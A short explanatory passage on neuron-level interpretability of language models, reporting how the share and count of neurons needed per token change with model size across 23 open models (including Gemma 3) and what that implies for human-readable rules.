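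That result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In all four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has many more neurons in total.

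Cammarata expects neurons in larger models to be narrower and easier to recognise. If he is right, these neurons will provide clearer conditions for rules, but each prediction will depend on more of them. A rule short enough for a person to read would then have to leave out most of the neurons that contributed to the prediction.
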